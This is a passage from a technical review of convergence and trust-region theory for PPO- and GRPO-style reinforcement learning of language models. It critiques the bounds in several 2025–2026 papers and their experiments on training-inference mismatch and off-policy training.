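|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.7 |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0 |

Clipping leaves the full gradient on a token whose probability has moved against its advantage. When a token with a negative advantage has become more likely, clipping doesn't limit the multiplier on the gradient of its log-probability, so a ratio of 50 with an advantage of −1 gives a multiplier of −50. Clipping also doesn't pull a ratio back into the interval, and the ratio can keep growing because the gradients of other tokens change the same weights.

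Immediately after sampling, every ratio is 1, so the first gradient step on a batch is an ordinary policy gradient step. (This assumes that the sampling and training software compute the same probabilities, but the results often differ slightly.) A run that takes one step per batch, as the original GRPO run did, is therefore ordinary policy gradient, whatever its clipping interval. If a developer splits each batch into four minibatches and takes a step on each, clipping can affect only the last three steps.

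Clipping can have no effect even when each batch is reused many times. Su and colleagues trained a small policy on an eight-step game with a clipping interval of 0.95 to 1.05. With 16 updates per batch, runs with and without clipping were identical. With 64, clipping removed between 3.6% and 5.1% of the action terms and lowered the final return by 0.02 to 0.03 out of about 6.

### A guarantee for PPO with a learned critic

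Su and colleagues analyse PPO as a loop in which the policy and the critic train together. The algorithm collects $B$ complete trajectories and stores them with their rewards. It then makes $K$ updates on that batch before collecting a new one. Each update draws a random minibatch from the stored trajectories, recomputes the advantages with the latest critic, and takes one plain gradient step on the policy and one on the critic.

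They make six assumptions:

1. The expected reward has a maximum and is a smooth function of the weights.
2. The random variation in each policy update has finite variance.
3. The advantages never exceed a fixed size $A$, and the algorithm doesn't normalise them.
4. For any fixed policy, the critic's loss is convex near its best weights and rises at least quadratically away from them. Those best weights also move smoothly as the policy changes.
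5. The critic can represent the true values exactly.
6. The policy stays within a KL budget $\kappa$ of the sampling policy, averaged over everything the sampling policy could generate. The score, meaning the gradient of an action's log-probability, never exceeds a fixed length $M$.

The theorem also requires every relevant action to have a probability of at least $p_{\min}$ under every policy, which limits the importance ratio to $R=1/p_{\min}$. Clipping can't impose this limit, because a bad token that has become more likely keeps its full gradient. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* that another recent convergence proof also keeps probabilities away from zero.

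The theorem limits the average squared gradient over $T$ updates:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t<T}\mathbb E\lVert\nabla J(\theta_t)\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-c}\left[\frac{4(J_{\max}-J(\theta_0))}{\eta T}+2L\eta\sigma^2+4F+E_{\text{critic}}\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the policy's learning rate, $L$ the smoothness constant and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the updates. $J$ is the expected return divided by the number of steps $H$. The number $c$ measures how strongly policy and critic errors feed each other, and the proof needs it to be below 1. Both $c$ and $E_{\text{critic}}$ vanish if the advantages use complete observed returns instead of the critic's predictions of later rewards. What remains is $F$, which more training doesn't reduce:

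$$F=\underbrace{16R^2M^2A^2\min\{1,\tfrac{S}{4B}\}}_{\text{batch}}+\underbrace{8M^2A^2\kappa(1+\sqrt H)^2}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{8M^2A^2\kappa(1+1/\epsilon)^2}_{\text{clipping}}$$

The batch term accounts for the policy overfitting to chance features of the $B$ sampled trajectories, out of $S$ possible ones. The drift term arises because the stored trajectories come from an older policy, and the clipping term accounts for the gradients that clipping removes. The $T^{-2/5}$ rate holds only if the batch grows and the KL budget shrinks as the run gets longer.

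Su and colleagues tested the bound on a game with two steps and two actions, which has only four possible trajectories. The policy always gives each action a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, so the squared gradient can never exceed 1/432, or about 0.0023. Over 32 runs of 8,192 updates, the squared gradient averaged 0.00028, but the bound was 7.5, which Su and colleagues acknowledge is vacuous. They calculated that 500 billion trajectories would lower the bound to 0.0021, which is below 1/432. For longer versions of the game, the number of trajectories that suffices for a given accuracy grows roughly as $H^{17}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, so doubling $H$ multiplies it by about 131,000.

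### The floor for a language model

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Their probabilities sum to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/150,000 and $R$ is at least 150,000. The factor $\min\{1,S/4B\}$ equals 1 for any feasible batch, because there are already 22.5 billion possible two-token responses. The batch term is then at least

$$16\times150{,}000^2\,M^2A^2=3.6\times10^{11}\,M^2A^2$$

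Even without the theorem, the squared gradient norm can't exceed $M^2A^2$, because the gradient is an average of products of a score with norm at most $M$ and an advantage of size at most $A$. The theorem also multiplies $F$ by 4, so its limit is at least $1.44\times10^{12}$ times this trivial bound. Changing the learning rate, clipping interval or KL budget doesn't help, because none of them appears in the batch term.

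The theorem holds for any smaller verified limit $R$ on the ratio. An algorithm could enforce $R=1.2$ by discarding every token whose ratio leaves the interval, whatever its advantage, but the bound would still be at least 92 times the trivial limit. The smallest possible $R$ is 1, because ratios average 1 under the sampling policy, and this still leaves a factor of 64. With $R=1$, bringing the bound below the trivial limit takes more than $16S$ rollouts per batch, which is 360 billion for two-token answers to a single prompt.

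Su and colleagues also prove a version for critics that store a separate value for each state. Its bound does not involve the number of complete trajectories, but its batch term has the same ceiling of $16R^2M^2A^2$. The term falls below that ceiling only when the batch is large compared with the square of the number of combinations of prefix and next token. For two-token answers to one prompt, that takes about $10^{27}$ rollouts, assuming the critic's values and the advantages have similar ranges. Su and colleagues note that the number of prefixes can itself grow exponentially with length.

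The drift and clipping terms are less of an obstacle. For 1,000-token responses and $\epsilon=0.2$, they add up to about $35{,}000\,\kappa$ times the trivial limit, so they stay below it if $\kappa$, the KL divergence per token, is under about $2.8\times10^{-5}$. For 10,000 tokens, the threshold is about $3\times10^{-6}$. Small enough updates could meet either threshold, and a developer could estimate whether a run does.

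The batch term is also partly an artifact of the proof, which treats the difference between the sampled batch and the whole population as a bias. This is necessary when later updates depend on the same batch. But if a run takes one step per batch and its gradient estimate is unbiased, the error is noise that averages to zero, and a small learning rate suppresses it. For these runs, the older theory of plain policy gradient gives a better guarantee.

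Su and colleagues use language model fine-tuning as a motivating example, but they say that their guarantees "do not cover unrestricted neural PPO". Their abstract also offers theoretical guidance for tuning, which their experiments do little to support. In the theory, a narrower clipping interval makes the bound worse for a fixed KL budget. They caution that the actual bias needn't behave this way, and they compared only one interval against no clipping, so the effect of narrowing the interval is untested. The theory also implies that the critic should learn fast relative to the policy. In the eight-step game with clipping and 64 updates per batch, a slow critic had about 14 times the error of a fast one, yet its policy finished with a slightly higher return (6.017 against 5.999). A policy given the exact values finished lowest, at 5.997. These differences are tiny, but they don't suggest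 that critic error was limiting performance.

### PPO as approximate gradient ascent

Döring and colleagues set aside PPO's usual justification as a trust-region method. They treat it as policy gradient with some free extra steps. The first step on each batch follows the true gradient, apart from sampling error, and later steps follow a surrogate $g$ that becomes less accurate as the weights move away from $\theta_{\text{old}}$. Their central result is that this error grows at most linearly:

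$$\lVert\nabla J(\theta)-g(\theta,\theta_{\text{old}})\rVert\le b\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

The proof starts from an exact identity: the new policy's expected return minus the old policy's equals the sum of the old policy's advantages, averaged over the states and actions that the new policy visits. Using the old policy's advantages therefore introduces no error, and the only error before clipping comes from using the states that the old policy visits. If the score (the gradient of a token's log-probability) has bounded norm, a small change in the weights changes each token's distribution by a proportionally small amount, and these changes accumulate along the response. Clipping removes a token only when its probability ratio has moved more than $\epsilon$ from 1. Markov's inequality limits how often that happens, so clipping adds a term proportional to $1/\epsilon$ to the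 error bound.

If $N$ is the number of batches, $\Delta_0$ the initial shortfall from the best achievable return and $G$ an upper limit on the length of $g$, the theorem for exact gradients is

$$\min\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2\le\frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta NK}+\frac{\eta^2}{6}(K-1)(2K-1)\,b^2G^2$$

provided that $\eta$ is below $1/L$. With $K=1$ the second term disappears, leaving the standard result for gradient ascent.

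The constants are enormous for long responses. Without discounting, as is usual for language models, $G$ is $2MH^2$ for rewards of at most 1. The smoothness constant $L$ grows as $H^3$ and $b$ as $H^4$. Much of this growth comes from the general proof allowing a full reward at every token, which lets advantages reach $2H$. A verifiable reward is given once per response, so advantages never exceed 1. Repeating the proof with this smaller limit gives $G=MH$ and $b$ of about $M^2H^3$.

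For small learning rates and the best choice of $K$, the theorem's bound on the squared gradient becomes $(3\Delta_0bG/N)^{2/3}$. With 1,000-token responses, 1,000 batches and $\Delta_0=1$, this is about $5\times10^{10}M^2$ with the original constants and $2\times10^6M^2$ with the smaller ones. The true squared gradient can't exceed $250M^2$, because the scores of different tokens are uncorrelated and a 0/1 reward differs from a baseline of 1/2 by at most 1/2. The smaller constants therefore tighten the bound by a factor of about 25,000, but it is still vacuous, at about 8,000 times the largest value the squared gradient could take.

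Döring and colleagues describe their constants as "huge" and say that they provide structural understanding rather than direct practical insight. They leave GRPO to future work.

Their proof doesn't need a minimum probability, because they change the clipping rule. They drop every token whose ratio leaves the interval, regardless of its advantage, so all four multipliers in the earlier table would be zero. They call this more conservative than PPO, but it also removes the gradients that correct mistakes. For example, a token with positive advantage whose ratio has fallen below the interval gets no gradient to raise its probability. In their theorem for sampled gradients, the vocabulary size reappears, but it multiplies the learning rate, so a small enough learning rate can offset it. That isn't possible with $p_{\min}$ in the other theorem.

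### Does real training meet the assumptions?

A transformer might be trained with GRPO, the Adam optimizer and top-p sampling. Top-p sampling draws each token only from the most likely ones, keeping just enough of them to reach a total probability such as 0.95.

| Assumption | Does the run meet it? |
|---|---|
| Smooth expected reward | Not with one constant for all weights. In a limited region it can hold, with an unknown constant. |
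| Bounded score | As for smoothness. |
| Realizable critic | GRPO has no critic, and its normalised advantages fall outside the theorem of Su and colleagues. |
| Population KL budget | Automatically with one step per batch. Otherwise GRPO doesn't enforce it. |
| Minimum probability | No. Top-p sampling sets many probabilities to exactly zero. |

Limits on smoothness and the score are hard to justify for a network because it multiplies weights together. Suppose a token's logit is the product of two weights, $w_1w_2$, and its probability is $p$. The derivative of its log-probability with respect to $w_1$ is $w_2(1-p)$, which has no upper limit because $w_2$ has none. A transformer multiplies weights across many layers, so it doesn't satisfy the assumption by Döring and colleagues that a single limit holds for all possible weights. Su and colleagues need a limit only in the region of weights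 that training reaches, which is more plausible but no easier to quantify.

GRPO's normalised advantages have a maximum size of $\sqrt{n-1}$ for a group of $n$ rollouts, or 7.9 for a group of 64. But Döring and colleagues also include an error term for any systematic difference between the estimated and true advantages. GRPO compares each response with the average for its prompt, whereas a token's true advantage compares the expected reward after that token with the expected reward just before it. Part of the difference depends only on the text before the token, so it cancels out of an on-policy gradient, but their theorem still counts this harmless part as error. Su and colleagues handle the cancellation correctly for their own critic.

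GRPO's KL penalty limits the distance from the reference model, not from the policy that sampled the current batch, so it doesn't enforce the KL budget either. Measuring the KL divergence on that batch isn't enough by itself, because the policy has adapted to those samples. Su and colleagues give a stopping rule that guarantees the policy stays within the budget, but the rule uses the maximum score and ratio, so for a language model it has the same problem with $p_{\min}$.

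The set of tokens that top-p keeps changes as the policy changes, so restricting the minimum-probability assumption to that set does not solve the problem. A token that the sampler excluded can later become one of the likeliest, and its ratio would then have a denominator of zero.

Using Adam also departs from both proofs, which analyse plain gradient steps. Adam rescales each weight's gradient and mixes in gradients from earlier steps. Even if clipping zeroed the gradient of every token in a minibatch, Adam's momentum would still move the weights.

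### Earlier tests of the theory

Well before researchers applied these algorithms to reasoning models, they had questioned whether the algorithms behave as their theory describes. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared deep policy gradient methods with their motivating theory and found that the estimated gradients correlated poorly with the true gradient, the critics failed to fit the true values, and the surrogate objective didn't match the actual reward landscape. According to the summary of this work in *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications* (2019), the gradient estimates worsened as training went on and as tasks became harder. The learned critic reduced variance only marginally compared with no baseline.

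These findings differ in how seriously they undermine a convergence proof. A poor correlation with the true gradient is compatible with convergence, because noise averages out over many small steps. If the noise in each estimate is ten times as long as the true gradient, the typical cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.1, but the average of 100 independent estimates has a similarity of about 0.7. The finite-variance assumption allows such noise, although more variance slows progress. The critics' failure is more serious, because it contradicts the assumption that the critic can represent the true values. Su and colleagues extend their theorem to imperfect critics, but with a higher floor. The mismatch with the reward landscape matters most for runs that reuse each batch many times, because only the steps after the first depend on the surrogate being accurate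 away from the policy that generated the batch.

The same group then published *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), a case study of PPO and TRPO. Döring and colleagues cite it for the claim that PPO's decisive advantages are hard to identify in practice.

Parts of the 2018 test are easy to apply to a language model. A developer can freeze a checkpoint, compute gradients from two independent sets of rollouts and measure their cosine similarity. After each reuse step, the developer can also compare the surrogate gradient with one computed from fresh rollouts of the updated policy. This would show how quickly the surrogate gradient becomes inaccurate, and would estimate the quantity that $b$ bounds, without the factor of $H^4$.

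### What the proofs establish

The proofs establish that reusing a batch is a valid approximation to gradient ascent as long as the policy stays close to the one that sampled the batch. They also show that clipping and training a critic alongside the policy don't prevent convergence to a stationary point, but neither theorem shows that the policy reached is a good one. The numbers from Su and colleagues' small games are useless, but the games satisfy every assumption at every step of training, which shows that the assumptions can all hold at once.

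The analysis by Döring and colleagues also implies a trade-off that practitioners could test. When the learning rate is well below $1/L$, the best number of steps per batch is inversely proportional to it:

$$K^\star=\frac1\eta\left(\frac{3\Delta_0}{N\,b^2G^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

Halving the learning rate should therefore roughly double the best amount of reuse and leave the best achievable bound unchanged. The constants are far too loose to predict $K^\star$ itself. The inverse relationship between learning rate and reuse doesn't depend on them, but Döring and colleagues didn't test it.

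Döring and colleagues also tested a practical improvement that came from writing the algorithm down exactly and doesn't depend on the convergence theorem. PPO commonly estimates advantages by averaging forecasts that cover different numbers of future steps, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ per step. Near the end of an episode, the standard formula moves all the weight for unavailable forecasts onto the longest one left. With $\lambda=0.95$ and ten steps remaining, that forecast gets 63% of the weight. Döring and colleagues instead rescale the weights of the available forecasts, which reduces the longest one's share to 8%. On the Lunar Lander benchmark, averaged over 20 seeds, PPO learned substantially faster with this change when the formula used the actual end of each episode. The correction doesn't apply to GRPO, which doesn't use these forecasts.

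## Trust-region bounds for long sampled responses

Unlike convergence proofs, which cover a whole training run, trust-region theory covers a single update. It bounds the error in using the surrogate objective to estimate how that update changes expected reward. The trust region is the set of policies close enough to the one that sampled the rollouts for the surrogate to be reliable. For responses of a few thousand tokens, the classical theory makes this region so small that real training systems can start outside it.

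### Where the square of the length comes from

Let $\mu$ be the policy that samples the rollouts and $\pi$ the policy after an update. Responses have $T$ tokens, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Take any response and record, after each token, the probability that $\mu$ would go on to finish it correctly. Suppose these probabilities are 0.25 at the prompt, then 0.60, 0.40 and finally 1, because the answer turns out right. The changes are +0.35, −0.20 and +0.60, and they add up to 0.75, which is the reward minus the starting value. Each change is the advantage of one token under $\mu$. The sum works out this way whichever policy wrote the response, so averaging over responses from $\pi$ gives the performance difference identity, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002 and from which Döring and colleagues start their proof:

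$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{c\sim d_t^{\pi}}\big[g_t(c)\big],\qquad g_t(c)=\sum_v\pi(v\mid c)\,A_t^{\mu}(c,v)$$

Here $c$ is a context (the prompt plus the tokens so far), $d_t^\pi$ is the distribution of contexts that $\pi$ reaches at token $t$, and $g_t(c)$ is the average advantage of the next token that $\pi$ samples given $c$.

The rollouts come from $\mu$, so the surrogate averages the same $g_t$ over $\mu$'s contexts instead. Its error is

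$$\text{Error}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb E_{c\sim d_t^{\pi}}[g_t(c)]-\mathbb E_{c\sim d_t^{\mu}}[g_t(c)]\Big)$$

The classical bound limits each term with two factors. Both use total variation (TV) distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest TV distance between the two policies' next-token distributions in any context. Under $\mu$ the advantages in a context average zero, so $g_t$ reflects only the probability that $\pi$ has moved, and its size is at most $2\epsilon$. The contexts also drift. Both policies start from the same prompt, and each token adds at most $\epsilon$ to the distance between their context distributions, which at token $t$ is therefore at most $(t-1)\epsilon$. The two averages of $g_t$ differ by at most twice its maximum size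 times this distance, so

$$|\text{Error}|\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}4(t-1)\epsilon^2=2T(T-1)\epsilon^2\le T(T-1)\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence in any context. The last step is Pinsker's inequality, $\epsilon^2\le\delta/2$. The square of the length appears because each token's advantage factor multiplies the drift from every earlier token, and $T$ tokens make $T(T-1)/2$ such pairs.

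*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates this bound for 4,096 tokens and a $\delta$ of 0.0001, which gives the error of 1,677 mentioned earlier. With the same $\delta$ and 100 tokens, the error would be 0.99.

### Why the sampler and the learner disagree

$\pi$ and $\mu$ usually differ even before the update, so taking small steps doesn't guarantee a small $\delta$. One program, such as vLLM, samples the rollouts, and another, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the gradients. The two assign different probabilities to the same token even when they load the same weights, a problem called the training-inference mismatch.

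Rounding is one cause. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The two programs add numbers in different orders and often store intermediate values at different precisions. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting differences clustered tightly around zero in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token.

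A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only the few subnetworks, or experts, that score highest for it. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts run, and this affects every later layer. Yu and colleagues found that these models have a heavy tail of large differences and that routing disagreements are a major amplifier. Li and colleagues give the example of a token with probability 0.9 in the sampler and 0.001 in the learner, and put its importance ratio at about 900. The ratio is actually 0.001/0.9, or about 0.001. A ratio of 900 would require the probabilities to be reversed. The sampler would then draw the token only about once in a thousand times it reached that context, though a large batch will still contain some such tokens.

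Stale weights are another cause. To keep hardware busy, asynchronous systems go on sampling with old weights while the learner moves ahead. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this lag from the numerical discrepancy by computing one more probability, using the learner's software with the sampler's weights:

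$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{lag}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}}_{\text{numerical}}$$

In their runs, the numerical part stayed roughly constant. The lag grew with each update, and it biased the next update, which made the next lag larger.

The worst token matters more to the classical bound than the typical one. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference in token probability within a batch is small, but that the largest can reach 1.0. A difference of 1.0 means that one program gives a token probability 1 and the other gives it probability 0, so $\epsilon$ equals 1 before the model has learned anything.

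### Tighter bounds that remain vacuous

Li and colleagues improve the classical bound mainly by bounding the drift of contexts more tightly. Their coupling bound uses the fact that a TV distance can't exceed 1. Their Pinsker-marginal bound adds up KL divergences over the earlier tokens and converts to TV distance only at the end, so the bound on drift grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Their mixed bound limits the drift at every position by the divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole responses. An adaptive bound replaces the worst-case TV distance at each position with the average at that position.

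The table gives the values for 4,096 tokens. The KL column assumes a $\delta$ of 0.0001 and a KL divergence $K$ of 0.01 for the whole response. The last column also assumes TV distances of 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole response, which are smaller than the KL values imply.

| Bound | Size for small divergences, from KL | From KL alone | With TV values too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T(T-1)\delta$ | 1,677 | 839 |
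| Coupling | as classical, with caps | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker-marginal | $\tfrac43T^{3/2}\delta$ | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Adaptive, worst case | depends on the data | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Mixed | $2T\sqrt{\delta K}$ | 8.2 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues report a 409-fold improvement, from 1,677 to 4.1, but these numbers come from different columns. Within either column the improvement is about 205-fold. The improvement also depends on $K$ being small. If every token had the worst token's KL divergence of 0.0001, $K$ would be 0.41, so for $K$ to be 0.01, the average token's divergence must be about 41 times smaller than the worst token's.

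The abstract calls the resulting guarantee non-vacuous. However, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an error of up to 4.1 is still vacuous at the paper's own example values. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if the surrogate predicts a gain above 4.1. A TV distance of 0.05 between whole-response distributions already means that expected reward can't change by more than 0.05, so the surrogate would have to overstate the true gain at least 80-fold before the guarantee applied. In fact it can't. Moving a probability of $\epsilon$ between tokens changes the chance of success by at most $\epsilon$, not $2\epsilon$, which halves the error bound and keeps the predicted gain below 2.1. (The adaptive bound could be lower when a few tokens account for most of the divergence, but the table has only its worst case.)

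The bounds become informative when the divergence is small enough. The Pinsker-marginal bound falls below 1 when $\delta$ is below about $3\times10^{-6}$, which is 35 times smaller than in the example. The classical bound falls below 1 when $\delta$ is below about $6\times10^{-8}$. Certifying a gain of one percentage point would require a $\delta$ of about $3\times10^{-8}$, even with the Pinsker-marginal bound. The training runs in the paper used a threshold of 0.05. With $\delta$ set to that threshold, the mixed KL bound is about 183 if $K$ stays at 0.01.

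### Masking whole responses

Li and colleagues' Trust Region Masking (TRM) excludes an entire rollout from the gradient if the KL divergence at any position exceeds $\delta$. However, the theorem assumes that the divergence is at most $\delta$ at every *reachable* context, and sampling without truncation makes almost any string of tokens reachable.

Li and colleagues note in a remark that if the assumption holds, no rollout ever exceeds the threshold, so the mask removes nothing. If it fails, the algorithm optimizes a different objective from the one in the theorem, and the error bound no longer holds. A high acceptance rate doesn't restore the guarantee, because the few rejected responses may have enormous importance ratios. They recommend the acceptance rate as a diagnostic for the assumption and suggest keeping it above 70%, although even one rejection disproves the assumption.

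The paper's argument against masking individual tokens is that it changes the loss but leaves the two policies exactly as far apart as before. This argument also applies to the paper's own method, because dropping a whole response doesn't bring the policies closer either.

An appendix proves a version without the global assumption. This version lowers the guaranteed gain by the rejection rate, the TV distance between whole responses, and an error bound for accepted responses. At 70% acceptance, rejection alone lowers the gain by 0.3. Without further assumptions, that error bound contains the factor $e^{(T-t)\tau}-1$, where $\tau$ is the largest log-ratio that the mask allows. With a $\tau$ of 0.01 and 4,096 tokens, this factor reaches about $6\times10^{17}$.

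Masking did help in training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems with GRPO, using vLLM to sample and FSDP to compute gradients, and tested it on the AIME 2025 contest. Adding PPO clipping to token-level importance weights made training less stable. Masking responses whose maximum KL exceeded 0.05 kept the gap between vLLM and FSDP bounded while the AIME score rose, and masking those whose average KL exceeded 0.001 also worked. With looser limits of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average, neither rule worked alone, but using both did.

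These results support filtering out badly mismatched responses, but not the claim that the maximum is the quantity to control. The paper proves that the average can be small even when one context is arbitrarily bad, yet limiting the average was enough to stabilise training.

Masking on the maximum also penalises long responses. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the mask keeps about 90% of responses with 1,000 tokens, 66% with 4,096 and 19% with 16,384. Li and colleagues therefore propose variants that score a response by an average over its tokens.

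### Small learning rates and the right anchor

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive the same quadratic bound in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* and use it to criticise PPO's clipping rule. The bound depends on the distance between two distributions, whereas PPO checks the probability ratio for one sampled token. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although the probability has changed by only about one percentage point. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a change of 19 points, the ratio is 0.81, which is just inside the usual interval, so PPO does not clip it.

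Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) blocks an update when it would push a token's ratio further from 1 and the two distributions are already too far apart. Storing full distributions takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses the change in the sampled token's probability. This is only a lower bound on the TV distance. If the sampled token stays at 0.5 while the other half of the probability moves from one alternative to another, the estimate is 0 but the true distance is 0.5. DPPO therefore can't certify that the policy is inside the trust region. Its thresholds are also far larger than the theorem would allow. At a TV distance of 0.15 per token, one of the settings used, the quadratic bound for 8,000 tokens is about 2.9 million.

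Qi and colleagues also prove a bound that grows with the sum of the TV distances along the response, and call it tighter for long responses. When rewards are at most 1, the bound subtracts four times this sum from the surrogate's predicted gain. But the average distance of a token's probability ratio from 1 is twice its TV distance, so the predicted gain can't exceed twice the sum. The bound therefore never guarantees an improvement, however small the update.

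The experiments are much more informative than these bounds. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% training accuracy. They found that a trust region matters even with learning rates as low as one in a million. Policy gradient with importance weights but no trust region developed a growing mismatch and collapsed, whether or not the weights were capped. DPPO reached nearly perfect training rewards.

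They then tested which policy the trust region should be centred on. Common open-source implementations recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training software and clip relative to those. The only old policy in the performance difference identity is the one that sampled the data, which is a theoretical reason to measure distance from the sampler's probabilities instead. MiniRL, the method of Zheng and colleagues, uses recomputed probabilities, and it collapsed. The best evidence is that DPPO, which had been stable, also collapsed when they switched it to recomputed probabilities and changed nothing else.

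Li, Zhou and Lan found a related failure with stale weights. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown for 40 steps while the sampler kept its initial weights. Accuracy fell from 8.2% to 0.0% under PPO with clipping relative to the learner just before each batch. Their own method, which clips relative to the learner's probabilities at the sampler's weights and corrects the numerical discrepancy separately, reached 31.7%. Recomputed probabilities can therefore work as an anchor if the numerical discrepancy is corrected separately, so the conclusion of Qi and colleagues is slightly too strong. On-policy training reached 46.5%, so no correction recovered all the accuracy lost to staleness.

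The cause of the mismatch also affects which correction works. When the sampler had current weights but used 8-bit numbers, Li, Zhou and Lan matched on-policy accuracy with score centering, which subtracts the sampler's average gradient of the log-probability in each context. With stale weights, score centering alone reached only 12.2% accuracy.

In a final experiment, Qi and colleagues looked for the updates that cause collapse. Starting from the unstable method, they blocked only updates that lowered the probability of a token from a below-average response by at least 0.5. Blocking these updates, which were at most 0.5% of the total, prevented collapse, but raising the threshold to 0.8 did not. In larger runs on models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO, even though both methods measured distance from the sampler. DPPO also did better without copying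 the sampler's expert choices into training than the baselines did when they copied them.

### Correcting for the drift

Importance weights could in principle remove the surrogate's error instead of limiting it. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, derive the exact weight for the gradient at token $t$:

$$\mathcal R_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid c_i)}{\mu(y_i\mid c_i)}$$

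The last ratio corrects for the choice of token, and the earlier ones correct for the drift of contexts, which GRPO ignores. But the product of the ratios is noisy. If the log-ratios are independent and Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the product's variance is $e^{t\sigma^2}-1$, or about 28,000 for a standard deviation of 0.05 and 4,096 tokens.

Even weighting each token by its own ratio can add noise. Yu and colleagues measured the mismatch in a trained mixture-of-experts model and calculated that using exact per-token weights instead of none raises their bound on the gradient's squared error more than 20-fold. Their alternative caps the ratio more tightly for tokens the model is confident about. It had the best average accuracy of the methods they compared on three mixture-of-experts models.

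Cai and colleagues' method, Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization (TAPO), replaces $\mathcal R_t$ with its $t$-th root. This controls the noise but removes most of the correction. If a 1,000-token prefix is 20 times as likely under the current policy, the exact weight is 20 and TAPO's is 1.003. The theorem motivates TAPO but does not apply to it, because TAPO changes the weight so much.

TAPO also narrows the clipping interval along the response, from 0.2 on either side of 1 to less than 0.001. Training collapsed when the researchers removed clipping, and also when they kept the exact product but discarded extreme values. On Qwen3-8B-Base, TAPO averaged 41.0% on four maths contests, against 27.7% for GRPO, 39.0% for DPPO and 40.5% for RIPO, an earlier method from some of the same researchers. GRPO's training had collapsed, which may explain much of TAPO's lead over GRPO. The half-point lead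 over RIPO is weak evidence that correcting the drift helps, particularly since the scores come from each method's best checkpoint.

The same theory can lead to quite different designs. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a bound that weights each token by the number of tokens still to come, so its method limits early tokens more strictly and sets a cumulative budget for the prefix. TAPO, by contrast, gives early tokens the widest interval. The two methods don't strictly contradict each other, because they limit different quantities, but neither schedule follows from the classical bound alone.

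### Training on old data deliberately

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, reject the premise that rollouts should come from something close to the current policy. Their method, OAPL, starts from the objective of maximizing reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the sampler. The optimal policy for this objective satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-V^\star(x),\qquad V^\star(x)=\beta\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

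OAPL estimates $V^\star$ from a group of rollouts and trains the policy by least squares to make the two sides of the equation match. The equation holds for every response, so the data need not come from the current policy, and the loss needs no importance weights or clipping.

In the maths experiments, OAPL updated the sampler only every 50 iterations, while the GRPO baseline used data at most one iteration old. OAPL scored higher on all three sets of contest problems, averaged over three runs, and it remained stable with updates every 100 iterations. In the code experiments, it updated the sampler about every 400 gradient steps. It matched DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same base model with a variant of GRPO, using about 200,000 rollouts to DeepCoder's 650,000.

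The result shows that fresh rollouts aren't necessary, but it is weaker evidence against trust regions. OAPL still has a KL penalty relative to the sampler's policy, the same reference policy that worked for Qi and colleagues. The GRPO baseline clipped relative to the learner's previous policy, which is close to the setup that collapsed in their tests. Clipping relative to the sampler would have made GRPO a fairer baseline.

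The derivation also doesn't describe the runs very well. Ritter and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 1 to estimate $V^\star$ but 0.001 in the regression. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the estimated $V^\star$ is 0.357, and the regression's target is for each correct response to become $e^{643}$ times as likely. But if correct responses start with a total probability of a quarter, they can become at most four times as likely on average. The penalty is therefore much weaker than the theory suggests, and why OAPL is stable remains an open question.

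### Diagnosis, design or guarantee

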